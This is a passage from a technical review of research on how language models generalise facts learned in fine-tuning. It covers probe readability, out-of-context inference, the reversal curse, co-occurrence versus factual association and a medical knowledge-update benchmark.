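Recall here means how accurately the original model answers the ordinary question, such as which continent Paris is in. The other three controls are the number of possible answers, the number of subjects in the training set, and how often the subjects appear in a large public collection of pre-training text. After controlling for all four, readability still accounts for about half to two thirds of the remaining variation between relations.

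Recall alone looks like a fairly good predictor, but much of that is because relations that a model recalls well also tend to be easy to read from its representations. Some of recall's influence remains after accounting for readability, so knowing a fact still makes some difference.

The result doesn't depend on the particular labels. In the smallest model, Mehri and Schütze repeated all 70 relations with labels from 13 other categories, such as artifacts and events, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93. Randomly reassigning the animals made equally little difference.

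The high correlation is less surprising given how similar the two tasks are. The probe learns from examples to sort places by continent, and the fine-tuned model learns to sort the same places into the same groups under different names. Both should do well when the places in each group have similar representations. Still, fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights, so the model could have learned to read out facts that a linear probe misses, though it seems that it mostly didn't.

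### What the wrong animals reveal

Each animal stands for one of the original answers, so the researchers could translate a model's errors back into those answers. If the model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has treated Munich as an Asian city. They checked whether each of 37,571 errors was among the probe's top three answers for that subject, or among the original model's top three when asked directly. They also tried simpler explanations, such as the most common answer in the training set. When several explanations fitted an error, they split the credit equally.

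The probe's top three answers received 21.5% of the available credit, and the original model's top three 11.5%. Some matches would occur by chance, particularly if a model gives a few labels very often. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled each fine-tuned model's wrong answers among the subjects it got wrong. This kept the frequency of each label but broke the link between labels and subjects. The probe's share fell to 8.8%, and the original model's to 7.3%.

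This control matters because a preference for one animal would be a surface pattern, as when models in Pletenev and colleagues' experiments answered "Alençon" thousands of times. The difference between 21.5% and 8.8% shows that many errors depend on how the model represents the specific subject. It is also stronger evidence than the correlations across relations because it concerns individual answers. But the other 78.5% of the credit either went to other explanations or belonged to errors that no explanation fitted, so the probe alone doesn't fully explain what the fine-tuned models do.

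### Why some facts are easier to read

The idea that models read out some facts linearly goes back to *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), which studied 47 relations, such as the instrument a musician plays. For 48% of them, a single linear formula applied to the model's representation of a subject reproduced the model's own answer for most subjects. For others, including who runs a company, no such formula worked well, even though the model often answered correctly.

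They also ran a causal test, using the formula in reverse to calculate how the representation of Miles Davis would have to change for the answer to become "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Then they made that change inside the model and checked its answer. A probe can find information that a model never uses, but a successful edit shows that the model's answer depends on that information. The test concerns how a model answers a question, not what it learns from fine-tuning.

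How well a linear formula can read a fact from a model's representation of a subject may depend more on the subject than on the relation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), such a formula matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries' capitals and 7.5% of people's fathers. The researchers tried to predict such differences without using the relation. They gave the model a neutral prompt, the subject followed by "is known for", and used an approximation of the model's later layers to estimate which words its representation of the subject favoured. The linear formula tended to work better for relations whose correct answers ranked higher among these words. The rank correlation across 28 relations was 0.74 in the main model and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six others.

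So perhaps a model can build most easily on the facts most prominent in its representation of a subject. When writing freely, the model mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's mother 10% of the time. Rohweder and colleagues stress that their main result is also a correlation.

They also identify a problem with scoring only the first token. When the model was asked where somebody studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, which is little evidence of whether it knew the place. Mehri and Schütze treat answers that share a first token as one answer, so the University of Oxford and the University of Tokyo would get the same animal in their design, and the model could do well by learning a feature of the names.

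Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose a mechanism that could make facts active. They show mathematically that a small transformer can store a subject's facts by adding together one vector for each of its attributes. The vector for Paris would contain a part for Europe, a part for the French language, and so on, and the feed-forward layer would only have to select the part that answers the question. The researchers trained small models, which developed this structure. To check that the feed-forward layer worked as a selector, they froze it and gave the subjects suitable new vectors for a new set of facts. The layer retrieved these facts without further training.

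If larger models store some relations this way, training on Paris and other European cities would attach "crab" to the part of those cities' representations that stands for Europe. Munich's representation also contains that part, so the model could link Munich to "crab" too. If every city had an unrelated key in the model's memory, learning about Paris would not change its answers about Munich. But overlap can also do harm. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, training on invented towns damaged the model's answers about real cities more when the towns' and cities' representations were more alike.

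### Links between questions, and links between subjects

Peng and colleagues measure whether changing a model's answer to one question about a person is likely to change its answer to another. Mehri and Schütze measure how easily one relation can be read across many subjects. A model could do well on the second measure and badly on the first. For example, it might represent Indianapolis clearly as an American city but still answer that someone who has just moved there lives in India.

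The measures also differ in whether they account for correctness. Peng's correlation can be high even when the link is wrong, as with X+1 and X+2, so the researchers have to check the weights of W separately. The probe's score counts only correct answers, so a strong but wrong link lowers it. This may partly explain why one number predicts transfer so well in Mehri and Schütze's experiment.

Both measures can vary. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) found that how linear a relation appears depends on the model, the layer and the wording of the question. Mehri and Schütze's probe depends less on wording because it reads the model at the subject's name, which often comes before the rest of the question.

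The evidence mainly lacks a test that changes readability itself. Mehri and Schütze compare relations that differ in many ways, and their four controls can't cover all of them. Places on the same continent tend to share languages, climates and styles of name, while people who play the same instrument may have little else in common. A group with many shared properties would be easier for the probe to recognise and for a fine-tuned model to learn, even if the readability of the original fact had no effect.

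One could test this by removing the directions that encode the continent from the model's representations, keeping them out during fine-tuning, and leaving the other differences between places as intact as possible. If the model still associated Munich with crab, it must have relied on something else that European cities share.

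## Living in Paris, speaking French, coding in Java

In Mehri and Schütze's test, a model had to apply to Munich a new label it had learned for Paris. Huang and colleagues looked at two facts about the same person. They argue that when a model learns that Raul lives in Paris, a single mechanism, out-of-context reasoning, can lead it to infer both that he speaks French and that he codes in Java, which they call a hallucination. In out-of-context reasoning, the model answers a question using facts from training that aren't in the prompt, and it links things that occur together in the training data whether or not one has any bearing on the other.

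### One hundred people and five pairings

The experiment works as follows:

1. The researchers took 100 fictitious names and paired five cities with five languages. They assigned 20 people to each pair.
2. They fine-tuned a model on the city of all 100 people, but on the language of only four people in each group. The model therefore saw 100 cities and 20 languages.
3. They asked the model for the languages of the other 80 people.

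They repeated this with four pairings that pre-training doesn't support. One matched the same cities with the wrong languages, so that Parisians spoke Mandarin and Berliners spoke French. The others linked a person's country of birth to a programming language, profession to a disliked colour, and sport to a kind of music. Java in Paris is only an illustration, since the programming languages in the experiment were Python, Julia, Assembly, C and MATLAB.

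For each question, the researchers ranked ten candidates by probability (in the first test, the five cities and the five languages) and noted the position of the expected answer, counting from 0. Random guessing among all ten gives a mean rank of 4.5. A model that has learned only that a language comes after "speaks" gets a mean rank of 2, whichever language it prefers, because all five groups are the same size. To score below 2, the model must use something it has learned about the person.

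| Model | City → real language | City → wrong language | Country → programming language | Profession → colour | Sport → music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

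Every model learned the real pairing almost perfectly, but the results for the other pairings are mixed. OLMo learned to link sports with music nearly as well as cities with their real languages, but its score of 1.84 for professions and colours is hardly better than 2. Qwen scored worse than 2 on two pairings, which suggests that it often ranked cities or countries above the languages it should have chosen from.

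Gemma's score of 0.19 for wrong languages shows that it would usually give the wrong language as its answer, because a mean rank that low requires the wrong language to come first for at least 81% of the people. Llama's 1.18 and OLMo's 1.33 don't show this. A model could ignore the 20 examples and rank French first for everyone in Paris, and the expected answer, Mandarin, would still have a rank of 1 if it came second.

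The researchers also tried six learning rates for each model and pairing, and reported the result from the one with the best test score. The table therefore shows how well models can draw these inferences under favourable settings, and ordinary fine-tuning may produce fewer of them.

A second experiment used 500 real people from PopQA, a question-answering dataset, and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. The models learned the sport of half the people. For the other half, the mean rank of the sport paired with their birthplace ranged from 0.68 for Gemma to 3.30 for Qwen. A model that had learned only to answer with a sport would average 4.5. The effect therefore isn't limited to invented names or to facts phrased as statements.

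### Why French comes more easily than Java

Huang and colleagues suggest that models learn the real pairing better because it agrees with what they learned in pre-training. Inferring Java also requires more learning than inferring French. A model already knows that Parisians speak French, so it only needs to learn that Raul lives in Paris to infer his language. It must also learn the link between Paris and Java from a few examples before it can infer that he codes in Java.

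An earlier experiment shows that models can infer the real language without any examples. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B on facts about 20 invented people and 20 real cities, and never on the conclusions. They used two tests:

- In the first-hop test, the model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo. It must then complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". The new fact is the first step of the inference.
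- In the second-hop test, the model learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe. It must then name the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple. The model already knows the first step, from temple to city, and the new fact is the second.

The researchers ranked the correct answer among the 20 possible ones, with 0 as the best rank, so guessing gives a mean rank of 9.5. Fine-tuning on the facts improved the mean rank from 9.25 to 0.00 in the first-hop test and from 9.50 to 1.80 in the second-hop test.

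If existing knowledge makes the real pairing easier, it should also make the wrong languages especially hard, because they conflict with what the model already learned about Paris. Wrong languages were the hardest pairing for Qwen, Mistral and Llama. But Gemma and OLMo did worse on professions and colours than on wrong languages, even though those pairings don't obviously conflict with anything from pre-training, so conflict with old knowledge is only part of the explanation.

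### Where the model stores the new fact

Feng and colleagues sort the components involved in drawing a conclusion into three groups. A component is an attention head or feed-forward layer at a particular position in the prompt. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components process the prompt so that it retrieves this fact, and downstream components turn the retrieved fact into an answer. In the first-hop test, upstream components pass on a representation of John Doe, informative ones turn it into Tokyo, and downstream ones turn Tokyo into Japanese.

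To identify these groups, the researchers measured how various changes to the network affect the log-probability of the correct answer:

- For an informative component, they replace its original weights with the fine-tuned ones and leave the rest of the model alone. The correct answer should become more probable.
- For a downstream component, they keep the original weights but supply the input that the component would receive in the fine-tuned model. This should also help.
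- For an upstream component, they replace its output with an average value. This should do more harm when the later layers have their fine-tuned weights, because those layers now contain a fact to retrieve.

Testing every component this way would take many runs, so they estimated the effects with a linear approximation.

In the first-hop test, the new fact was mainly in the early and middle feed-forward layers, at the position of the person's name. Late layers at the end of the prompt then supplied the language. In the second-hop test, early and middle layers retrieved the temple's city, and late layers held the name of the new mayor.

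The researchers checked this by keeping some of OLMo's 32 layers fixed during fine-tuning:

| Layers kept fixed | Mean rank, first-hop test | Mean rank, second-hop test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts perfectly whether none of the layers, the first 24 or the last 8 were held fixed. In each case it could complete "John Doe lives in" with "Tokyo", but it could reliably name John Doe's language only if the early layers had been free to change. This makes sense if a fact has to be in place before later layers can use it, because a fact stored in the last eight layers would then come too late for the model to look up the language of Tokyo.

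### How pre-training could teach a model to draw conclusions

Storing a fact in the right layers helps only if other layers can already use it. Feng and colleagues propose that models acquire this ability when they are trained on a conclusion that follows from a fact they have already learned. If a model has learned that someone lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the statement that the person speaks Japanese, it can memorise the second statement separately or learn to derive it from the first.

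They tested this by making up two verbs and assigning each city a random animal. If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained the model on both kinds of statement for 80 people, then on only the "dax" statements for 20 new people, and asked for the new people's animals. The model did much better if it had learned the first 80 people's cities before their animals, or both together, than if it had learned the animals first. In every case it had learned all the training statements, so the difference came from the order.

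In a second test, they looked in the model's weights for the rule linking cities to animals. They trained a model on the 80 people's cities and then on their animals, and recorded how the second stage changed the weights. They added this change to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same people. If the change contained a general rule, the second model should give the animals that match its own cities. The mean rank of those animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the added change came from a model trained only on the animals, the mean rank was 8.38.

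The original animals also had a mean rank of 3.30 in the second model, so the weight change contained some memorised answers along with the rule. The effects were weaker in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2, and they depended on the learning rate. At roughly three times the usual rate, OLMo learned the facts in the first-hop and second-hop tests just as well but was much worse at drawing conclusions from them. The model drew some correct conclusions about new people even when the animals came first, and Feng and colleagues don't know why.

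### Why a one-layer model makes the same inference

Pre-training can't explain why a model would link countries to programming languages at random. Huang and colleagues looked for an explanation in a much smaller network, with a single attention layer and no pre-training. With its attention fixed, the network amounts to a table W with a row for each answer and a column for each person and relation. The score of an answer is the sum of two entries:

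score(French | Raul, speaks) = W(French, Raul) + W(French, speaks)

The "speaks" column raises the scores of all languages, and Raul's column has to favour French among them.

In a transformer, this table is the product of the output matrix and the value matrix, which are trained separately. Theorists often replace the two with a single matrix because it can represent the same tables. The researchers trained both versions on 80 people and 20 pairings, and included the conclusion for only one person in four. Both fitted the training data, but only the two-matrix version gave the right conclusions for the other people.

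Many different tables fit the training data, and gradient descent tends towards particular ones. With a single matrix, it tends towards the table with the smallest sum of squared entries. With two matrices, it favours a small nuclear norm. This is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the strength of each independent pattern in it. The nuclear norm tends to be small when a few shared patterns account for the whole table. It comes in because small weights in the two matrices keep the nuclear norm of their product small:

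nuclear norm of W = smallest possible ½ (sum of squares in A + sum of squares in B), where AB = W

A table with two people and one missing entry shows the difference:

| | Lives in Paris | Codes in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest when x = 0. A model that minimises it draws no conclusion about Raul. For a two-by-two table, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of squares plus twice the absolute value of the determinant:

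(nuclear norm)² = 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

| x | Sum of squares | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 5.25 | 2.50 |

The nuclear norm is smallest when x = 1. Raul's row then matches Alice's, so one pattern describes both people. With x = 0, the table needs two patterns. The calculation doesn't use the columns' meanings, so it gives the same result if the second column is "Speaks French".

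This table simplifies the problem Huang and colleagues study. It fixes the known entries at exactly 1, while they require only that each correct answer in training score at least 1 higher than every competing answer. Their table also has many possible answers and separate columns for the relations.

The number of people matters as well. Suppose we know that Alice codes in Java but don't know what four other Parisians code in, which matches the 20% in the main experiment. If all four have the same unknown entry x, the square of the nuclear norm is 6 + 4x² + 4|x − 1|, which is smallest at x = 0.5. This agrees with the lower bound that Huang and colleagues prove for their own problem:

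lead of the right conclusion ≥ min(√(people with known conclusions / people without), 1)

The right conclusion has a lead over the others even if the training data give the conclusion for only one person per group, which helps explain why four examples were enough in the larger models. With a single combined matrix, the right conclusion has no lead.

The proof of this lead assumes fixed attention and describes the limit of very long training, but large language models have many layers and a history of pre-training. The theory treats French and Java as equally easy to infer, so it can't explain why models learned the real pairing better. It also can't explain Feng's result about training order, because it assumes that the model trains on all the statements together.

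### One mechanism or two?

The small network learns a column for Raul that resembles Alice's and favours Java directly, without going through Paris. Feng and colleagues describe a model that first retrieves the city and then looks up the language, perhaps using something like the linear links between cities and countries. Both routes give the same answers, so we can't tell from the rankings in Huang's main experiment which one the large models use.

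Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found signs of the direct route in larger models. They first extended the nuclear-norm argument to chains of two facts, a → b and b → c, where the model never sees a → c. Small models trained from scratch connected the two facts only when the training data also included b → b, which repeats the middle item. They proved both the failure and the success for the simplest chains in a one-layer model. They call that model's solution a shortcut because it links a straight to c.

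They then fine-tuned pre-trained models on single facts, such as who wrote a novel and where that author was born. They prompted the models with the novel's title followed by "was born in the city of", leaving out the author. Although this prompt makes no sense, fine-tuning had made the author's birthplace a more probable completion. The increase was larger when the model could also answer the full two-step question. This suggests a direct link from novel to city, though a model might also treat the prompt as a clumsy question about the author.

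The shortcut works less well when many chains start from the same subject. As Lin and colleagues increased the number of chains per subject from one to nine, the accuracy of models built like Llama, Qwen and Gemma fell steadily from almost perfect. A real person has a birthplace, an employer, a spouse and much else, so a large model that relied on this shortcut alone would probably make many more mistakes than Huang's tests show.

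The evidence that a single mechanism explains both kinds of inference is incomplete. Large models infer both real and arbitrary links, and a simple network can learn either kind in the same way. But a large model could infer that Raul speaks French by looking up the language of Paris, and infer that he codes in Java because its representation of him has become similar to its representation of Alice.

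Freezing the last eight layers during fine-tuning might help to distinguish between these explanations. Doing so barely affected the results of Feng's first-hop test, where those layers already contained the links between cities and languages. If a model infers Java in two steps and stores the new link from Paris to Java in its last layers, freezing them should prevent it from inferring Java but not French.

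### Is it a hallucination to say that Raul codes in Java?

Huang and colleagues classify the inference about French as generalization and the one about Java as hallucination, because where people live affects what they speak but not what they code in. Yet they score answers like the Java one as correct. In their experiment, all 20 people in a group share a programming language, and the training data omit it for 16 of them. If Raul belonged to a group that codes in Java, the answer would be true in that invented world.

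This can reasonably be called sound induction. The training data cover 20 people in five groups, and everyone in a group uses the same programming language. If the five languages were equally common and unrelated to the groups, the chance of such agreement would be about one in 30 billion. Someone who knew only these texts should expect the pattern to continue. Even a standard Bayesian estimate that uses only the four Parisians, and starts with no preference among the five languages, gives another Parisian a (4 + 1) / (4 + 5), or about 56%, chance of using Java and an 11% chance of using each of the others.

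Mehri and Schütze defend this kind of inference with the example of Mary, who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French. No text states her native language, but a model should still assume it is French. Arbitrary inferences also count as successes in Feng's experiment. The link between Tokyo and the tiger is just as arbitrary as the one between Paris and Java, but in that experiment, naming the right animal shows that the model has learned to draw conclusions.

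The model's answer about Raul could be called a hallucination for two reasons. First, the four Parisians who code in Java are weak evidence about him. Pre-training data contains plenty of evidence that programmers in the same city use different languages. The four might also work for the same company, and nothing suggests that the training texts describe a random sample. Second, someone who asks what Raul codes in probably wants a fact about Raul, and may not realise that the answer is a guess based on four other people.

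Such guesses can be hard to detect. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people whose surnames predicted attributes such as their birthplace, and varied how strong the connection was. As the connection grew stronger, methods that use a model's confidence or internal representations to detect hallucinations became much less reliable. Models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people did so less often, and larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better. The researchers also tested existing models, including GPT-5, on real questions. The models were more confident when the things named in the question and answer often appeared together in Wikipedia articles, even when the answer was wrong.

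But when a surname in the experiment correctly predicts the birthplace 90% of the time, a guess based on it will be right for about nine in ten new people who follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also prove, for a simplified statistical model, that learners which generalise well will pick up such correlations. A learner that only memorises its examples avoids them, but it can predict almost nothing about new cases. Entirely removing the tendency to learn these correlations would therefore remove useful inferences too.

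Causation doesn't separate good inferences from bad ones either. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, although it doesn't cause one. It matters more whether the model's confidence fits the evidence. The training texts justify ranking Java first for Raul, but not stating as a known fact that he codes in Java. Mean rank doesn't measure this confidence, because a model that gives Java a 56% probability gets the same perfect score of 0 as one that gives it 99.9%. Huang's experiment therefore shows that models readily learn arbitrary associations, but not that they are too confident in them.

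The wrong answers about language are the strongest evidence of hallucination. Pre-training provides overwhelming evidence that most people in Paris speak French, and four invented residents who speak Mandarin are weak evidence against it. Gemma still ranked the wrong language first for most of the people whose language wasn't given in the fine-tuning data. Even this isn't clearly an error, because every fine-tuning example contradicted ordinary geography, and a careful reader might conclude that these people live in a fictional world with different rules.

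## Facts a model can repeat but not use

Huang's models linked cities to arbitrary languages after only a few examples. Yet fine-tuned models can miss a conclusion that follows with certainty from a new fact. A model that learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* may be unable to say who directed it. In such cases, the model often gives a false answer instead.

### Trained in one order, asked in the other

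Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a unique description, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these descriptions. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed.

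| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is the lower of the two partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

The researchers compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, to check whether the correct name had become more likely without becoming the top answer. They found no detectable difference. The result was the same with larger datasets, other settings and Llama 7B.

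The associative memory that Kaplan and colleagues use to explain forgetting suggests why models fail on the reversed question. Training on a name-first sentence stores the description under the key for Daphne Barrington, but to answer the reversed question, the model looks up the key for her description. There is no reason to expect an invented name and its description to have similar keys, so the training makes the model barely more likely to answer with her name.

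Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4, without fine-tuning, on facts about real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Across 1,000 celebrities, it named 79% of the parents. The researchers asked for the child only where GPT-4 had already named the parent, and it named 33% of these children, so the gap on those pairs is between 100% and 33%, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in each order in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals, although Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

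### What has changed since 2023

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* repeats the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, testing the correct name against three wrong ones. Before fine-tuning, the model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name before the description, it scored close to zero. Whatever the question, it chose names that other training sentences had taught it to produce after a description. This confabulation means the near-zero score reflects a bias towards those names as well as a missing link from description to name.

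The same model answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly when the whole training set was in the prompt. The researchers then asked a model to write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training texts, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy rose almost as high as with prompting. The added sentences contain no outside information, but they include reversed statements. The gain therefore shows that a model can prepare better training data for itself, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning taught the model to reverse facts.

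Plain fine-tuning looks better on two other datasets in the study. One has 69 syllogisms about nonsense words, with premises such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuned models did better than chance on these, perhaps because word associations happen to give the right conclusion for some forms of syllogism, but prompting did much better. The other dataset has 2,200 short documents describing 110 categories of animals and objects, again under nonsense names. Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, possibly by association. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may answer that eagles are birds because another sentence says that eagles have wings.

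Several groups have changed how models train. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once with its words in reverse order but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

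A model that scores better on reversed questions may not have stored a single fact it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that hide words and make the model restore them. Reversal worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Their probes and distance measurements suggest that the model stores the two directions as separate entries. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that even in a model that can read text in both directions, an edit can still fail to take effect when the question is reversed.

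*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes a more surprising remedy. The researchers paired real first names at random and taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". Accuracy on questions like "Who is Bob's wife?" stayed at zero. They then added sentences of the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which are true whoever the husband is and never mention Bob. Accuracy rose to nearly 50%, compared with about 1% for guessing among the 100 names. The added sentences make "Alice" a word the model has to predict, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary. They also give "Alice's husband" a second attribute, a wife, which the model can link to his name as Huang's models linked a city and a language.

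The structure of the training data matters too. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch on invented networks of relations could infer reverse facts they had never seen. Editing a fact in these models also changed its reverse.

A model that can reverse facts only when they are in the prompt must at least be able to identify which way a relation runs. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) tested this in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, using 5,457 sentences and five open models without any fine-tuning. For example, given a sentence that mentions Niels Bohr and his son Aage, the model has to choose "child", "father" or an unrelated option for the relation from Aage to Niels, and then for the relation from Niels to Aage. On sentences from one collection, the average score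 was 35 in the first direction and 54 in the second. On sentences from the other collection, the scores were 56 and 55, which was not a significant difference.

These scores may understate the models' ability. The benchmark's answer for Aage to Niels Bohr is "child", meaning that Aage is Niels's child. But some prompts define "child" to mean that the subject has the object as a child, so if Aage is the subject, the right answer is "father". Some models also scored below 3 out of 100, far worse than guessing, which suggests a systematic mismatch with the answer key or the answer format. The results therefore don't establish how often models really confuse the two directions.

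*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two ends of a statement may not produce a valid inverse, which a reversal test needs. "Alice lives in Paris" doesn't imply that the person who lives in Paris is Alice, and a model that said so would be making a new error.

### A chatbot that should speak German

Word order isn't the only obstacle. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can act on a description it has learned. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin replies in German, and Aardvark replies to a country's name with its international calling code. They fine-tuned a model on the descriptions, then had it answer 100 questions as each chatbot. The prompts gave the chatbot's name but not its task, and the training data contained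 no examples of the tasks.

GPT-3 trained on 300 identical copies of each chatbot description performed the described task at most 6% of the time. Without that training it scored 2%, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. Replacing the copies with varied paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised the score to 17%. Adding examples of other chatbots performing other tasks didn't help without paraphrases. Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions after seeing enough data, so acting on a description was harder than recalling it.

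A two-step version of the test replaced the name Pangolin with a phrase like "Latent's AI assistant". The model had to combine one document naming the company Latent as Pangolin's maker with another describing what Pangolin does. The best model averaged 9% across tasks, but results differed widely between them. For example, with one prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions.

A further experiment shows that a fact can influence a model even if the model seldom acts on it. The researchers took two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, one trained on all the descriptions and one on all except Pangolin's. They then rewarded both for writing film reviews as Pangolin, with up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German. After 500 steps, the first copy wrote in German 88% of the time, while the second never found the larger reward. The Pangolin documents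 must have caused the difference, since the copies were otherwise the same. The reward also made the first copy tend to speak German in the role of other chatbots, where this was unjustified.

### Words that appear together

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, offer a possible explanation for why paraphrases turn a fact the model can recite into one it can use. They argue that training may teach a model only that certain words appear together, which is enough to complete a familiar sentence, or it may teach a factual association, which the model can use in other tasks.

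They invented 20 countries, each with a capital, and gave each capital an animal it is famous for. Andoria's capital is Copperton, and Copperton is famous for its lion. They then wrote these facts in two ways:

- The plain texts state each fact directly, in ten different wordings.
- The indirect texts never put the answer next to the question. One such passage would give Copperton, Northbridge and a third city a colour each, with green for Copperton, and then say that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. The colours change from passage to passage.

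An indirect text mentions all three cities with Andoria and doesn't single out Copperton, so the model has to supply the capital on its own to predict "green".

Two ratios show what the model has learned:

comparison ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Northbridge | the same words)

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

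A model that has learned only which words go together should have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio near 1, because "Andoria" and "capital" make "Copperton" more likely with or without "not". Models trained on the plain texts showed this pattern, while those trained on the indirect texts scored high on both ratios. Since both groups started from the same pre-trained model, a general inability to handle "not" can't explain the difference.

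The researchers then tested whether the models could use the facts. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the results were:

| Test | Plain texts | Indirect texts |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same question with several animals to choose from | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
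| Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The first row alone doesn't show the difference in what the two models know. Using a larger model didn't help. A 70-billion-parameter model answered 35.0% of the two-step questions correctly after training on plain texts, compared with 91.2% after training on indirect texts.

The plain-text score on reversed questions is much higher than Berglund's. Every prompt here included five solved examples, which may have helped. The facts about capitals also trained the model to produce "Copperton", so it had already been trained to give that name when a question mentioned the lion and asked for the city.

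Zhang and colleagues next reset the fine-tuned weights to their old values, one layer after another, to see which layers each ability depended on. After training on plain texts, answering direct questions depended on the middle layers, while answering multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. After training on indirect texts, both depended on the lowest third. This fits Feng's finding that a model can draw some conclusions only if it stores the new fact in an early enough layer for later layers to use.

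The location is more a symptom than a cause, though. When the researchers let only the lowest third change during training on plain texts, two-step accuracy barely moved, from 38.8% to 40.5%. The model apparently learned the word pairings in the lower layers. Accuracy rose to 51.2% when they trained the whole model, reset the upper two thirds and trained again on the same texts. They reason that learning the word pairings had already minimised the training error, so nothing pushed the model towards the more useful form until the reset raised the error again.

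Indirect texts also give practice in picking an item from a short list, which could explain their advantage on multiple-choice questions but explains the two-step result less easily. The advantage also appeared with real facts recently added to Wikipedia. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 27.4% of multi-step questions correctly before training, 61.3% after training on plain statements and 74.6% after training on indirect texts. On single-step questions, it scored about 98% with either kind of text.

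### New results from cancer trials

Most of these experiments use a few dozen invented facts. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) built a larger test from real cancer research. Each of its 6,196 facts compares two treatments. One is that the drug combination FULV does worse than another, IFL, for colon cancer patients who have already had surgery. The researchers taught 283 facts published from 2025 onwards to five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, in weekly batches. They compared 12 methods, including three kinds of fine-tuning.

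The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for fine-tuning and for MEMOIR, which stores new facts in an added memory.

| What the model must do | Fine-tuning | MEMOIR |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the original question: superior, inferior or no different? | +49 | +60 |
| Answer it in other words | +36 | +51 |
| Answer it with the two treatments swapped | +19 | +14 |
| Compare the treatments in an open answer | about 0 | −1 |
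| Recommend a treatment | about 0 | −2 |

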